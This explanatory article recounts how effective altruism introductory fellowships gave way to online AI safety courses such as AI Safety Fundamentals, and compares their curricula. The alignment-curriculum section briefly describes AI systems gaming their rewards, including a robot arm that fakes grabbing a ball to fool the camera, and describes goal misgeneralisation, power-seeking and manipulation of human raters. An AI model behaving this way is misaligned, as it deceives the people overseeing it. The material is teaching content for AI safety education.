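# From introductory effective altruism fellowships to AI safety courses

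## What was an introductory effective altruism fellowship?

An introductory effective altruism fellowship is a free discussion course, usually about eight weeks long, in which a small group of newcomers reads and talks about effective altruism (EA), a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Student groups developed the course, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an organisation that supports EA groups, runs an online version. Many students first encountered the idea that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe in one week of such a fellowship. From about 2021, a growing number encountered it instead in courses devoted to AI safety, which is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It is not clear whether these courses replaced the fellowship, which was still running in 2026. Bluhm (2026), in *College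 students*, reported more than 130 sign-ups for Princeton's summer round alone.

### The ideas

*What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, a 2023 feature by Scott and Wall-Feng in Harvard's student newspaper, traces the movement to the early 2010s and the philosopher Will MacAskill. Effective altruists start from the observation that well-meant efforts differ enormously in how much good they do. They compare actions by their counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with the action and what would have happened without it. A common example in effective altruism readings is a soup kitchen that already has plenty of volunteers. Another volunteer hardly changes the amount of soup served, so that person might do more good elsewhere.

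Cause prioritisation applies the same thinking to whole problems: it means comparing them to decide which most deserves money or work. Fellows learn to look at a problem's importance (how much is at stake), its tractability (how much progress extra effort buys) and its neglectedness (how few people already work on it). One of the Harvard readings set this out as a product of derivatives. In words, the usual version goes:

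good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

The product gives the good done per dollar because the middle quantities cancel. The last factor is neglectedness. An extra $1,000 raises spending by 1% in a field that spends $100,000, but by only 0.001% in a field that spends $100 million. The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs have to come from elsewhere. Trials and prices are available for malaria, but nobody has comparable data for a catastrophe that has never happened. GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities, estimated that preventive malaria medicine cost about $7 per child.

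Fellowships introduced such catastrophes through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its defenders hold that future people matter as much as people alive now and that, barring disaster, there will be far more of them. If so, preventing an existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) could matter more than almost anything else. A sceptic can agree that future people matter equally but doubt that anyone knows how to help them. In *The Precipice*, which many EA groups read together, Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 10 chance of extinction from unaligned AI in the next century, higher than from any other source of risk. AI alignment is the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

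### How a fellowship ran

Students first had to apply, and some groups selected them carefully. *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective* (McCurdy, 2020) describes a joint fellowship of students at Yale, McGill and Northeastern that drew 80 applications for 16 places. Four organisers scored the forms with the names hidden, invited 44 applicants to half-hour interviews, and rated them on altruism, open-mindedness, enthusiasm and several other qualities. One was "potential receptiveness", meaning excitement about devoting a career to doing good or giving away a significant share of income. Applicants also had to choose something they believed and argue both sides of it. The Yale group later found that its selection process did not predict who stayed engaged, and McCurdy added a note to the post withdrawing the recommendation of the process. Columbia Effective Altruism used a much shorter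 application, *Columbia EA Arete Fellowship Application Fall 2025 (~6 minutes)* (2025), which was expected to take about six minutes.

Organisers then sorted the fellows into small groups, each with a facilitator who led the weekly discussion and was usually not a lecturer. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introductory fellowship guide to running and planning*, fellows spend an hour to an hour and a half on each week's readings before they meet. Organisers most commonly accept many applicants and split them into groups of two to five.

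The reporters Scott and Wall-Feng sat in on a Harvard fellowship in its second week, when the topic was global health. It felt to them like a class section. The four fellows who came had been assigned two blog posts, a lecture by an Oxford professor, a TED talk and some charts of life expectancy. The two student leaders asked them to define terms such as "importance", then let them argue about whether personal interests should affect the choice of a problem, a question the group left open. Near the end, each fellow had to pick one of GiveWell's top four charities and defend the choice. One chose a programme that pays caregivers in Nigeria to have their babies vaccinated, rather than one of the malaria charities.

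Other groups varied the routine. In McCurdy's fellowship, participants typed in questions and voted on which to discuss. The organisers reshuffled the groups every week so that nobody was stuck with a quiet group or a weak moderator. The organisers also held one-to-one conversations, where fellows could discuss career plans and ask for introductions to people already working on a problem. Fourteen of the 15 fellows signed up for at least one.

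The fellowship was meant to lead to further involvement in effective altruism. Some graduates took an "in-depth" fellowship, went on a retreat or facilitated the next round. Others became organisers. In McCurdy's round, ten of the 12 fellows from the three host universities joined the boards of their local groups. She called these results much better than usual and suspected that the pandemic summer had helped, because students had free time and wanted company.

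### A reading group with a grand name

*A collection of resources for Intro Fellowship organisers* (Buhl and Tan, 2022) defines the fellowship as a reading and discussion group, lasting several weeks, for people new to EA. Fellows received no salary and held no post. The name was partly marketing, as some organisers admitted. *Harvard's Agathon Career Fellowship*, Elmore's account of a career-planning course that Harvard graduate students ran in autumn 2018, explains that "fellowship" at Harvard implied only an application and several compulsory meetings. EA organisers used the word as often as they could because it looked better on a résumé than "club" or "reading group".

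CEA dropped the word "fellowship" from its online courses in 2021, when *There will now be EA Virtual Programs every month* (Chua and Abele, 2021) announced an "Introductory EA Program" instead. Asked why, Chua replied that people expect a fellowship to be highly selective, intensive and funded, so the term was misleading and bad for EA's reputation. Most local groups kept the word. A year later, an organiser at Louisiana State University urged them to drop it in *EA Groups Should Rename Intro Fellowships for Better Clarity*, because it could sound religious, too official or more prestigious than the course was.

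### Where the format came from

Harvard has the best claim to originating the format, though its first fellowship was different. In the Harvard group's early years, its organisers ran a "philanthropy fellowship", which Kuhn, in *Student group notes #6*, credits with getting the membership started. Fellows applied, had a short interview, attended talks and private dinners with speakers, and ran a fundraiser at the end. The advertised guests included the philosopher Peter Singer. Kuhn and his fellow organisers rejected almost nobody, but they kept the application because they thought people would value a group more if it seemed hard to enter. They also thought that students who promised at the start of term to attend might keep coming once they had coursework. Kuhn called these ideas theories. The later format kept the application and the commitment but replaced the star speakers with weekly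 readings.

*EA syllabi and teaching materials* (Wise, 2018), a list that Wise and others kept extending, includes semester-long EA classes that Berkeley students led in 2015 and 2016. But the version that spread was the Arete Fellowship (Greek for excellence), which The Vanderbilt Hustler, another student newspaper, dates to Harvard in 2018. That year, Harvard's undergraduates rebuilt their older programme around readings and guides that any group could copy. MIT's group ran an Arete fellowship the same autumn, and Brown's built a course on Harvard's syllabus in spring 2020. Stanford's first fellowship also used that syllabus, according to *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (Jeyapragasan, 2021). Yale's group had run its own fellowships for several years by 2020, mostly with content by a Yale organiser, Joshua Monrad.

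The format became standard between 2018 and 2021. Effective Altruism Duke's *Arete Fellowship Fall 2021* (2021), a call for applications, described a programme offered at dozens of universities. That November, Lin's *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* (2021) reported that most university EA groups were running one. By then many new organisers were using an eight-week curriculum that the Oxford group had written with CEA, instead of Harvard's nine-week one. Lin suspected that groups ran the fellowship partly because it was so easy to start, with syllabuses, discussion guides and facilitator training already available, but she did not think that was a good reason on its own.

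### CEA takes it online and funds new groups

The pandemic turned fellowships from a campus activity into an international one. Stanford moved its spring 2020 fellowship online and opened it to the public, which took little extra work because several committed members were willing to facilitate an extra session or two. *Stanford EA has Grown During the Pandemic; Your Group Can Too* (Jeyapragasan, 2020) reported that groups at UCLA, Caltech, Rice and Erasmus then ran fellowships jointly with Stanford's, and that more than a dozen organisers from other countries completed the course. Oxford opened its in-depth fellowship in the same way.

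CEA's online programme, EA Virtual Programs, grew out of these two and launched in early 2021, with Stanford organisers running the first global rounds. Nearly a thousand people had taken part by the middle of the year, and from August a new round began every month. Applicants needed a stable internet connection and intermediate English, but not a local group. Some used the programme to start one. An organiser who replied to Chua and Abele's announcement said the programme had interested enough people at his university to make a group possible.

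CEA also paid to have the fellowship run in person where no strong group existed. *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update* (CEA Groups Team, Rothman and Gledhill, 2022) describes the pilot of what became the University Groups Accelerator Program. The pilot took on seven groups in autumn 2021, at Berkeley, Georgetown, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, Georgia Tech, BYU Idaho and Williams. CEA gave the organisers regular calls, a sample semester schedule, coaching on recruiting with stalls and posters, and help in running the fellowship. It paid a stipend to the organisers but not to the "fellows". In total, 105 students completed the course, about 15 a group, and 30 groups joined the next round in spring 2022. One organiser from the pilot went on to a machine-learning bootcamp at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

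### Teaching people and finding people

Lin wrote that the fellowship's core purposes were to introduce students to the main concepts of EA and to let organisers screen for the most promising students. The EA Forum's *Introductory fellowship* entry likewise places the fellowship in the early or middle part of a group's "funnel", the series of steps by which a curious student becomes a committed member.

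Commitment here mainly meant planning a career around doing the most good. Jeyapragasan advised organisers to judge their work by how many members were doing this and were highly engaged with the EA community. He had found students far more receptive to talk of careers than of donations. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) used a similar measure when it reported that Brown's group had gone from no highly engaged members to 37 within a year, with an introductory fellowship among its main activities. The figure calls for some caution because the organiser CEA was funding also decided who counted as highly engaged.

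The two purposes conflict. McCurdy's moderators told fellows in the first week that the aim was to show them unfamiliar arguments, not to convince them, yet her group had chosen those fellows partly because they were likely to be receptive. Elmore felt this conflict in her own career course. She and her colleagues advertised it as help in finding the right career, then steered it towards the paths ranked highest by 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. She wrote that it felt like selling "a bill of goods". She thought a group should serve its members and build a community, and that targeted recruitment of promising people did not fit that aim.

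Lin had almost the opposite complaint. She argued that eight weeks was too slow for the keenest students, who might lose interest while they waited for the next weekly hour. She suggested a three-day retreat, or a three-week "sprint" meant primarily to identify promising people and follow up with them aggressively. She also gave the case against her proposal, which was that people about to change careers ought to have time to think, hear other views and find the weak points in the arguments.

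### AI as one problem among several

Groups advertised AI as one of several topics. Yale Effective Altruism invited students to discuss global health, extreme poverty, animal welfare, engineered pandemics, AI risk, nuclear security and climate change. For a five-week version at Wisconsin, *The Effective Altruism Fellowship* (Gehred, 2023) listed "transformative AI" after pandemics, climate change, mass incarceration, nuclear war and global poverty. At Harvard, global health and international development were two of the five major topics, and the fellowship did not cover longtermism until week five.

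The group that a graduate then joined could have a narrower focus, though the evidence here is two members' impressions of a single club, at Harvard. Zazie Huml, a member of the group's board, told Scott and Wall-Feng that it had no major initiative in global health when Huml joined: "It was only focused on longtermism and AI." Huml later led global health projects with the group's support. Nikola Jurkovic, the group's president, said that it tried not to favour any one problem, but guessed that more of its members worked on AI than on anything else.

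There is also little sign that the fellowship by itself pushed people towards AI. McCurdy's organisers surveyed their 15 fellows before and after the 2020 course, and the only statistically significant change was stronger agreement that more people should work on biosecurity. Even that change could be due to chance, because the survey asked so many questions of so few people.

Worry about AI does not strictly depend on longtermism. Jurkovic argued in 2022 that existential risks were among the most likely causes of death for people of college age. He assumed a 50% chance of superhuman AI by 2045 and at least a 10% chance of death if it came, which gives people alive today at least a 5% chance of dying from it. But the fellowship usually began with charity and the comparison of problems, went on to the moral claims of future people, and only then covered AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear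 war. A student who took up only the ideas from the first stage could finish the course supporting a malaria charity without having formed a particular opinion about AI.

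## How did a Cambridge reading group become an online AI safety course?

A student who finished an introductory fellowship in 2020 and wanted to learn more about AI risk had few places to go. In Cambridge, England, the only regular activity on the subject was a group run by Jamie Bernardi that discussed technical papers. Pour, who interviewed him for a podcast in 2023, introduced him as a Cambridge physics graduate who had worked as a machine-learning engineer.

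The reading group suited almost nobody. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not return after their first visit. It was unclear whether they needed to know machine learning, the technique of building software that learns from data. Experienced members repeatedly explained the same basic concepts, and attendance stayed low.

In November 2020 Dewi Erwan, of Effective Altruism Cambridge, discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, who offered to put together a curriculum. Ngo was then a doctoral student at Cambridge and had been a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind. He was working on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI by the time Filan (2022) interviewed him in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. As Bernardi remembered it, Erwan and Ngo wanted an onboarding course for the reading group.

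### How people learned the subject before

The usual advice to beginners in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post work on AI alignment. The posts were not arranged for teaching, and a beginner could not easily tell which were seminal, which were half-finished ideas, or which to read first. Everyone therefore had to build a picture of the field from scratch, and some people spent months or years doing so.

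The other common advice was to ask a researcher for a call. The researcher would explain the basics, recommend a few favourite posts, and then do the same for the next person who asked. This took time from the few people doing the research. It also favoured confident beginners, because others feared looking foolish or thought they did not deserve an expert's attention. Bernardi considered both methods tolerable for a small field, but they became burdensome as the amount of reading grew and more people asked for calls.

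Ngo selected and ordered material that other people had already written. An earlier project, RAISE, had tried and failed to write its own AI safety course. When its founder compared the two projects in November 2021, he decided that money, time and senior staff mattered less than he had thought. The Cambridge team could concentrate on running the course because they did not have to write it, and he was perplexed that nobody around RAISE had thought of using existing material. Ngo replied that he had not had time to write much himself, and that he had based the format on EA's university programmes.

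The new course therefore inherited its form from the introductory fellowship, but it spent every week on AI.

### The first two rounds

Erwan and Ngo first tried the curriculum with ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world. The leaders took the seven-week course in two groups of five from January to March 2021. Ngo facilitated one group and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, facilitated the other. The organisers hoped these leaders would facilitate later rounds. Afterwards, Ngo made major changes to the readings.

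Applications for the second round opened online in late May. Bernardi recalled this as partly an accident, because Erwan had been preparing a larger course in Cambridge when the pandemic struck. He may have misremembered the order, since the pandemic was already well under way when Erwan and Ngo had their conversation. Erwan had expected about 50 applications and was surprised by the response. Bernardi put the number at 230, while Erwan's figures from that year were 258 and 268.

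The course was called AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) and later became AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Ngo reported around 150 participants and 25 facilitators in the summer round, while Erwan counted 168 and 28. Most of them lived outside the UK.

The course began in mid-July with a talk by Ngo for people who knew little machine learning. Each week for the next seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and then met on Zoom for an hour and a half. Afterwards they could spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own.

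The organisers ranked participants by knowledge of AI safety, machine-learning skill and career stage, then grouped people of similar levels. This addressed the problem in Bernardi's reading group, where a beginner might sit next to someone who had followed the field for years. It also made scheduling difficult. Participants were sorted into batches of 15, and a program by Thomas Woodside searched for three meeting times that would each suit five of them and a facilitator. The online calendar that participants filled in showed people in India only one hour of each day, so Erwan had to collect their availability separately and enter it by hand.

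Few of the facilitators were established researchers. Erwan roughly classified 11 of the 28 as being at the level of a computer science undergraduate and another 13 as having machine-learning skills but no doctorate. All had some background in AI safety, but the 15 who answered a survey had read, on average, only about two-thirds of the core readings before the programme. The course could grow when calls with researchers could not, in large part because Ngo had to choose the readings only once and each group then needed only a facilitator who knew somewhat more than its participants.

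About 120 of the 168 participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions, although attendance in a few groups fell to zero. The 83 people who filled in the final survey rated the discussions 7.8 out of 10 and the readings 7.5. They rated the written exercises only 5.7, and many had skipped them because facilitators never brought them up. These scores probably overstate somewhat how much participants liked the course, since people who had lost interest were less likely to answer.

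### An "interest overhang"

Bernardi explained the unexpected demand as an "interest overhang", meaning that more people wanted to learn about a field than its courses and groups could take. Effective altruists had promoted AI safety for years, largely because it was neglected, but a neglected field also has few teachers, courses and junior posts. Many people had accepted the argument and then found nothing to do about it. Erwan compared this to a physicist telling everyone to take up quantum physics when no university offers a degree in it.

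The available information about the participants fits this explanation. Most had read a book or several blog posts about AI safety before they applied. After the course, the survey's respondents estimated that they had been 57.5% likely, on average, to pursue a career in the field before taking it. They already leaned strongly towards the subject, at least as they remembered it. Erwan offered another explanation, that people under lockdown were unusually keen on virtual programmes. That probably helped, but demand continued after the summer of 2021. *About us*, a history by BlueDot Impact, which took over the course, records 400 participants in 2022.

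Many applicants also heard of the course through effective altruism. The organisers advertised it on AI safety mailing lists, on the mailing list for EA groups and in those groups' chat workspace. In December 2021, CEA's EA Virtual Programs promoted the next round in the same notice as its own Introductory EA Program, with both due to begin in January. EA organisers evidently did not yet see the two as rivals.

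Bernardi concluded that a course is unlikely to create interest by itself, because people apply only when they already want to learn about the topic. For a field that few people had heard of, he recommended starting with advocacy, such as talks and blog posts. If he was right, AISF could easily replace the months of unguided reading that used to follow a fellowship, but it still relied on something else to get people interested. That could be an EA group, though Erwan also mentioned popular books, friends and YouTube videos.

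### Two early objections

Some people who already worked in AI safety doubted that the field needed a course. They had taught themselves from the original posts and papers, and they suspected that anyone serious could do the same. Bernardi partly agreed. He thought it plausible that people willing to work through the sources alone were likely to become successful researchers. He also admitted that it made little sense to teach large numbers of people when there were so few places for them to continue afterwards.

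He replied that even very able people lose time when they have to design their own curriculum, and may never come across the most important work. He also argued that a field eventually needs more people, and that an easier start brings more of them in. A public reading list, he added, shows outsiders what a field has and has not worked out, so they can criticise it or fill a gap.

Participants' comments from 2021 suggest that the course saved them time, though Erwan chose which comments to publish. One participant thought that without the course they would have spent another year or two reading papers now and then, with less idea of which ones mattered. Another thought they would probably have read most of the material eventually, but that the course had brought the best of it forward by months or years. Both might have learned the material alone, so their comments are compatible with the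 objection. It is also unclear how much participants needed the course itself once the reading list was public. A facilitator from the early 2022 governance course guessed that the curriculum supplied about 90% of the course's value, and advised people to start reading immediately rather than wait for the next round. Many of the 2021 participants, however, said they valued having a weekly meeting to prepare for because it made them do the reading.

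The other objection was that the course could do harm. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, few people seriously thought AGI might be built soon. A course explaining how powerful it could be might inspire some students to help build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi thought this caution reasonable. He believed some information is dangerous to spread, and that the course might conceivably send more people into developing AGI than into making it safe.

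He answered that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, and did not seem to be applying just to learn what AGI could do. He also said that AGI was regularly in the news after ChatGPT, so one more course could add little to the attention it got.

Neither answer fully meets the objection. An applicant's stated interest is weak evidence of what they will do several years later, especially as some of the best-known jobs in AI safety are at companies that are also trying to build AGI. The point about ChatGPT is stronger, but it could only justify continuing the course, not the decision to open it to the world in 2021, when nobody knew that ChatGPT was coming. Bernardi acknowledged that he had not satisfied everyone. He and his colleagues went ahead because they judged that making the field easier to enter was worth the risk.

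### A governance track

Some applicants in 2021 were more interested in policy than in technical research. For the summer round, the organisers assembled a short curriculum on AI governance, which is work on the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how AI is built and used. This curriculum replaced the last three weeks of technical readings. Three of the 28 facilitators specialised in policy or governance.

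A full governance curriculum, drawn up with governance researchers and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, followed in late November 2021. *AI Governance Course*, the post that announced it, made much the same argument as Bernardi had for the technical course. It said that many people were interested in governing very powerful AI, but that no introduction combined breadth, depth, career information and some pressure to keep going, and even a few of these were hard to find together. The programme offered eight weeks of readings and group discussions, along with talks and a four-week project, and took about two to four hours a week.

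From the round that began in January 2022, applicants could choose between two tracks. The alignment track was for people with a background in mathematics or computer science who were considering technical research, and the governance track was for people considering a career in policy. The organisers expected a shortage of qualified facilitators and offered each facilitator a stipend of about $1,000.

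### Leaving EA Cambridge

By this time the course had outgrown the way Erwan ran it. The first mistake he listed from the summer of 2021 was not setting up a proper team. He had handled much of the scheduling, the speaker events and the search for replacement sessions himself, while working for a local EA group that had other things to do.

In 2022 the people mainly responsible for the earlier rounds founded a separate non-profit, BlueDot Impact. Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022), a podcast episode from that November, introduced Erwan as a co-founder and the previous executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge. Bernardi was another co-founder. BlueDot Impact wrote in its announcement that the team had split off "so that we could focus solely on the courses". The team had been consulting teaching experts, improving how participants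 met one another, and collecting opportunities for them afterwards. It also wanted permanent staff who could keep improving the courses over several years.

The announcement presented BlueDot as a way to increase the number of people working on "some of the world's most pressing problems", rather than as an AI organisation. The same team had already run a course on alternative proteins, which are substitutes for animal products, and was planning one on biosecurity. The name irritated some people because another project called BlueDot already worked in biosecurity. The founders had discussed the clash with that project and decided to keep the name, partly because the public knew the courses by their own titles.

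The new organisation's money still came from effective altruism. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists $2,009,000 for BlueDot's general support. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the main funder of both EA fellowships and AI safety courses, and it classed this grant as work to grow the EA community. The grant appears to date from June 2022, because Open Philanthropy mentioned support in that month when it later gave BlueDot another £300,000. It said the later grant was instead meant to grow the community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks.

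On 13 December 2022, Bernardi posted on the EA Forum that applications were open for the next alignment course, which would run from February to April 2023. BlueDot Impact told applicants that the team was the same as in previous rounds. The format had also barely changed, with eight weeks of reading and online discussion followed by a four-week project, at around four hours a week.

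## What did each curriculum teach, and what did the AI course leave out?

By early 2023, a newcomer could take either course online for free, with a small group and a facilitator, in about eight weeks. The readings overlapped mainly in the EA course's material on AI.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introduction to Effective Altruism* is undated, but its contents match the revision that Dalton, Rothman and CEA Groups Team announced in August 2022 in *Give us feedback on the new version of the Effective Altruism Handbook!* Two editions of the alignment syllabus come from about the same time. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* sets out the 2022 edition, and Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* records its successor, which he facilitated, week by week.

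| Week | EA introduction, 2022 | AISF alignment, 2022 | AISF alignment, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | None | Introduction to machine learning | Introduction to machine learning |
| 1 | The effectiveness mindset | Artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence |
| 2 | Differences in impact (global health) | Goals and misalignment | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence |
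| 3 | Radical empathy (animals) | Threat models and types of solutions | Goal misgeneralisation |
| 4 | Our final century? (existential risk, pandemics) | Learning from humans | Task decomposition for scalable oversight |
| 5 | What could the future hold? And why care? (longtermism, forecasting) | Decomposing tasks for better supervision | Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight |
| 6 | Risks from artificial intelligence | Interpretability | Interpretability |
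| 7 | What do you think? (criticism of EA) | Agent foundations, AI governance and careers | AI governance, or agent foundations |
| 8 | Putting it into practice (careers, giving) | Projects, after four weeks' work | Projects, after four weeks' work |

One of the EA course's eight sessions was on AI, which was more than some earlier students got. The Swarthmore Effective Altruism Society's eight-week fellowship in autumn 2021 had no week on AI, only a heading among the optional readings on existential risk. The first three titles in CEA's outline were still on its *Introductory program* page in April 2025, so at least the start of the outline had changed little. AISF changed far more after early 2023.

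### What the EA course taught

The first session introduced "scope sensitivity", the idea that saving ten lives matters more than saving one and that people's feelings do not increase in proportion to the numbers. In the second, students looked at how much charities differ in the good they do per dollar. They then made a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from approximate figures, of their own lifetime income and what a tenth of it could achieve. A student who expects to earn $2 million would have $200,000 to give. Swarthmore's syllabus cited a cost of $3,000 to $5,000 per life saved through GiveWell's top charity, so her donations would save between 40 and 67 lives. CEA also asked students to choose one charity for an imaginary $1,000 and explain their choice. Swarthmore's fellowship promised a real $100 to the charity with the most votes.

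The third session covered impartial concern, the principle that distance, time and species should reduce the weight of someone's interests only if those factors are morally relevant in themselves. Before the meeting, students wrote a letter trying to change the mind of an imagined friend from the past who was complicit in slavery or some other injustice of the time. The readings then raised the possibility that farm animals are a group whom decent people ignore today.

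Students also learned to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has the same expected value as saving ten lives for certain. The course could then compare malaria with catastrophes that may never happen.

Session four covered existential risk and session five covered longtermism. Swarthmore's fellows had studied them in the reverse order. In CEA's version, students first read about a human-made pandemic worse than COVID-19, which would be terrible for people alive today whatever one thinks about future generations. A week later, they studied longtermism as a view that could "bolster" the case for reducing such risks. To examine their own views, they considered whether to save 100 people now by burying toxic waste that would leak in 200 years and kill thousands, and whether it would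 matter if the leak came after 2,000 years instead.

Dalton and colleagues put the content at very roughly 50% core principles, 30% longtermism and existential risk, 10% animal welfare and 10% global health. They gave AI more room than bednets partly because it is harder to explain. They also wanted the split to reflect the views of people long involved in EA, who on average would have given longtermist causes more than 60% of the movement's future resources. They saw a risk that students would "read the room" and conclude they were supposed to favour those causes, and the seventh session, on criticism, was partly a precaution against this.

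The EA course covered more subjects than AISF would, but readers of the announcement found weaknesses in the parts that AISF would leave out. One said that the global health section kept repeating that some charities are much better than others without examining why, and that anyone who had worked in aid would find it overconfident. He suggested giving students two trials of vaccine distribution in southern India and asking them to predict the result of a trial in the north. Denise Melchin, who wrote the main required reading against longtermism, was "a bit appalled" that her short personal post was apparently the best criticism the movement could offer. Dalton largely agreed with her.

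### What the alignment course taught

Ngo began with what AGI is and why machine learning might lead to it, then turned to what could go wrong. The two main faults he described arise in reinforcement learning, in which developers score a system's behaviour using a rule called the reward function and adjust the system to score higher.

Reward misspecification means that the rule for rewarding a system does not capture what the developers want. In one of Reynolds's examples, developers wanted a simulated robot arm to grab a ball. The arm instead scored well by moving between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to have grabbed the ball.

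Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward function is correct. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of a game level. The program might learn to go right, because in training that always led to the coin. If someone then moves the coin, the program will run past it, still playing skilfully. Ngo explained that a system does not use its reward function while it carries out a task, so the motives it acquired in training may differ from that function. He compared this to evolution, which favoured genetic fitness but produced people who care about other things. Reynolds gave the example of people who choose not to have children.

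The third idea was instrumental convergence. In a chapter of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives an intelligent system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Together, the three ideas make a simple case for concern: developers may fail to give a system the goal they intended, and most unintended goals would lead a very capable system to seek power. This case depends largely on whether trained systems have goals in the sense it requires. Ngo raised this for discussion by asking when it is useful to describe a chess program as having the goal of winning, and how its "goal" differs from a person's.

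The remaining weeks were mainly about remedies. The 2022 edition had a week on learning from humans, including the now-standard method in which people rate a system's outputs and developers train it to produce the kind the raters prefer. Ngo pointed out that this method can also reward manipulation, since it favours anything that impresses the raters. The early 2023 edition had no separate week on learning from humans, but gave each fault its own week and spent two weeks on "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise an AI whose work people cannot easily check.

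Task decomposition is one approach to oversight. In a project that both editions covered, researchers trained a language model to summarise a novel by summarising short passages, then summarising those summaries, until it had a single summary of the whole book. A person could check any step without reading the novel. Iterated amplification extends the idea by having people use a weak AI they trust to help them train a slightly stronger one, then repeat the process.

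Adversarial techniques set AI systems against each other. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer. In red-teaming, one language model searches for prompts that make another misbehave. The 2022 course already included both under other headings, and its participants played a version of the debate game in their weekly meeting. They also read about experiments in which human debaters exposed problems with debate as a method.

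Interpretability means looking inside a neural network to work out how it reaches its outputs. Participants read about researchers who traced how a vision network builds complex features from simple ones, and others who looked for human chess concepts in the game-playing program AlphaZero.

Ngo acknowledged that little of this was settled. No available technique had both good arguments that it would work on very capable AI and good evidence from existing problems. He wrote that decomposition and debate had better arguments than the methods already in use, but less evidence.

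In 2022 every group ended with short readings on agent foundations, governance and careers. Agent foundations is mathematical research into what it means for an AI to reason and act inside the world it is reasoning about. Ngo noted that researchers disagreed about how relevant it was to systems built with deep learning. In the early 2023 course, the last week covered governance by default, but groups could choose agent foundations instead. Reynolds preferred governance, but his group chose agent foundations.

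### One student in both courses

A computer science student who has heard nothing about AI risk would reach AI in the sixth week of the EA course. By then she would have compared charities, considered animals and spent half an hour practising calibration, which means learning to be right about 60% of the time when she says she is 60% sure.

Her required reading on AI takes a little over two hours. About an hour explains why people are worried, beginning with a general article from the news site Vox. She also reads short overviews of AI governance and of careers in AI safety research. The rest covers suffering risks (possible futures with suffering on an enormous scale) and how to change her mind in response to evidence.

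For this last purpose CEA taught Bayes' rule. In its simplest form:

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false)

If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will be very dangerous, their odds are 1 to 9. Evidence that is three times as likely if AI is very dangerous than if it isn't would raise those odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The difficulty is estimating how much more likely the evidence is. A persuasive article is weak evidence, because people could write one whether or not the danger is real.

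The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introduction to Effective Altruism* required students to accept little about AI. It told them that transformative AI "may well" be developed this century and asked whether society was ready for it. That week had no written exercise, and the important decisions came later. In the seventh session, students named an idea from the course that they had come to accept, then looked for the strongest case against it. In the eighth, according to Effective Altruism Hungary's edition, they wrote down which global problems they thought were most pressing, and could choose malaria. They also listed their three to five biggest uncertainties about that answer and what they could do about them in the next few weeks.

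A participant in AISF starts with AI, and can take an optional week on machine learning if she needs it. The first week's core readings take about 75 minutes. One is Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods using more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. Another summarises a forecast based on the computing power needed to train a network as large as a human brain, and concludes that training one will probably be feasible within four decades, though with a great deal of uncertainty. Ngo asked groups not to spend too long on the date, since most of the course did not depend on it.

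She has to take seriously the claims that people could build AGI, that machine learning is a plausible way to build it, and that its developers might understand little about how it thinks. She is free to reject them. In one prompt, Ngo asked for the most plausible ways the prediction of transformative AGI could be false, and how likely each was.

The second week takes about 90 minutes and covers the faults described above. For the exercise, a participant might design a toy experiment that demonstrates goal misgeneralisation, or explain why a system that exploits a badly written reward function is not an example of it. The third week of the 2022 edition covers how misaligned AGI could cause an existential catastrophe and how alignment work might prevent one. She never has to decide whether this problem matters more than malaria.

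Some readings were required in one course and optional in the other. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard was required in the EA course and optional in AISF, where Ngo recommended it as more accessible than the core readings. Ngo's own *AGI safety from first principles* was optional in the EA course and required in AISF. CEA listed the AISF curricula first among its further resources on alignment. A student who took the EA course and then AISF would have repeated very little.

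### The governance syllabus

The governance track that began in January 2022 had a different purpose. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) told organisers of local groups that its curriculum was an efficient way to gain basic knowledge for "research or policy work on the governance of transformative AI". Transformative AI usually means AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The course therefore started from the assumptions that such AI was a realistic prospect, that governments and companies could affect how it turned out, and that participants might want to help them. These assumptions would seem strange to someone mainly concerned with biased hiring software, which is also a matter for AI governance.

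The organisers could draw on earlier reading lists. Wise records one on AI and international security from 2018, one on AI and China from January 2020, and one on AI governance from Oxford in spring 2020.

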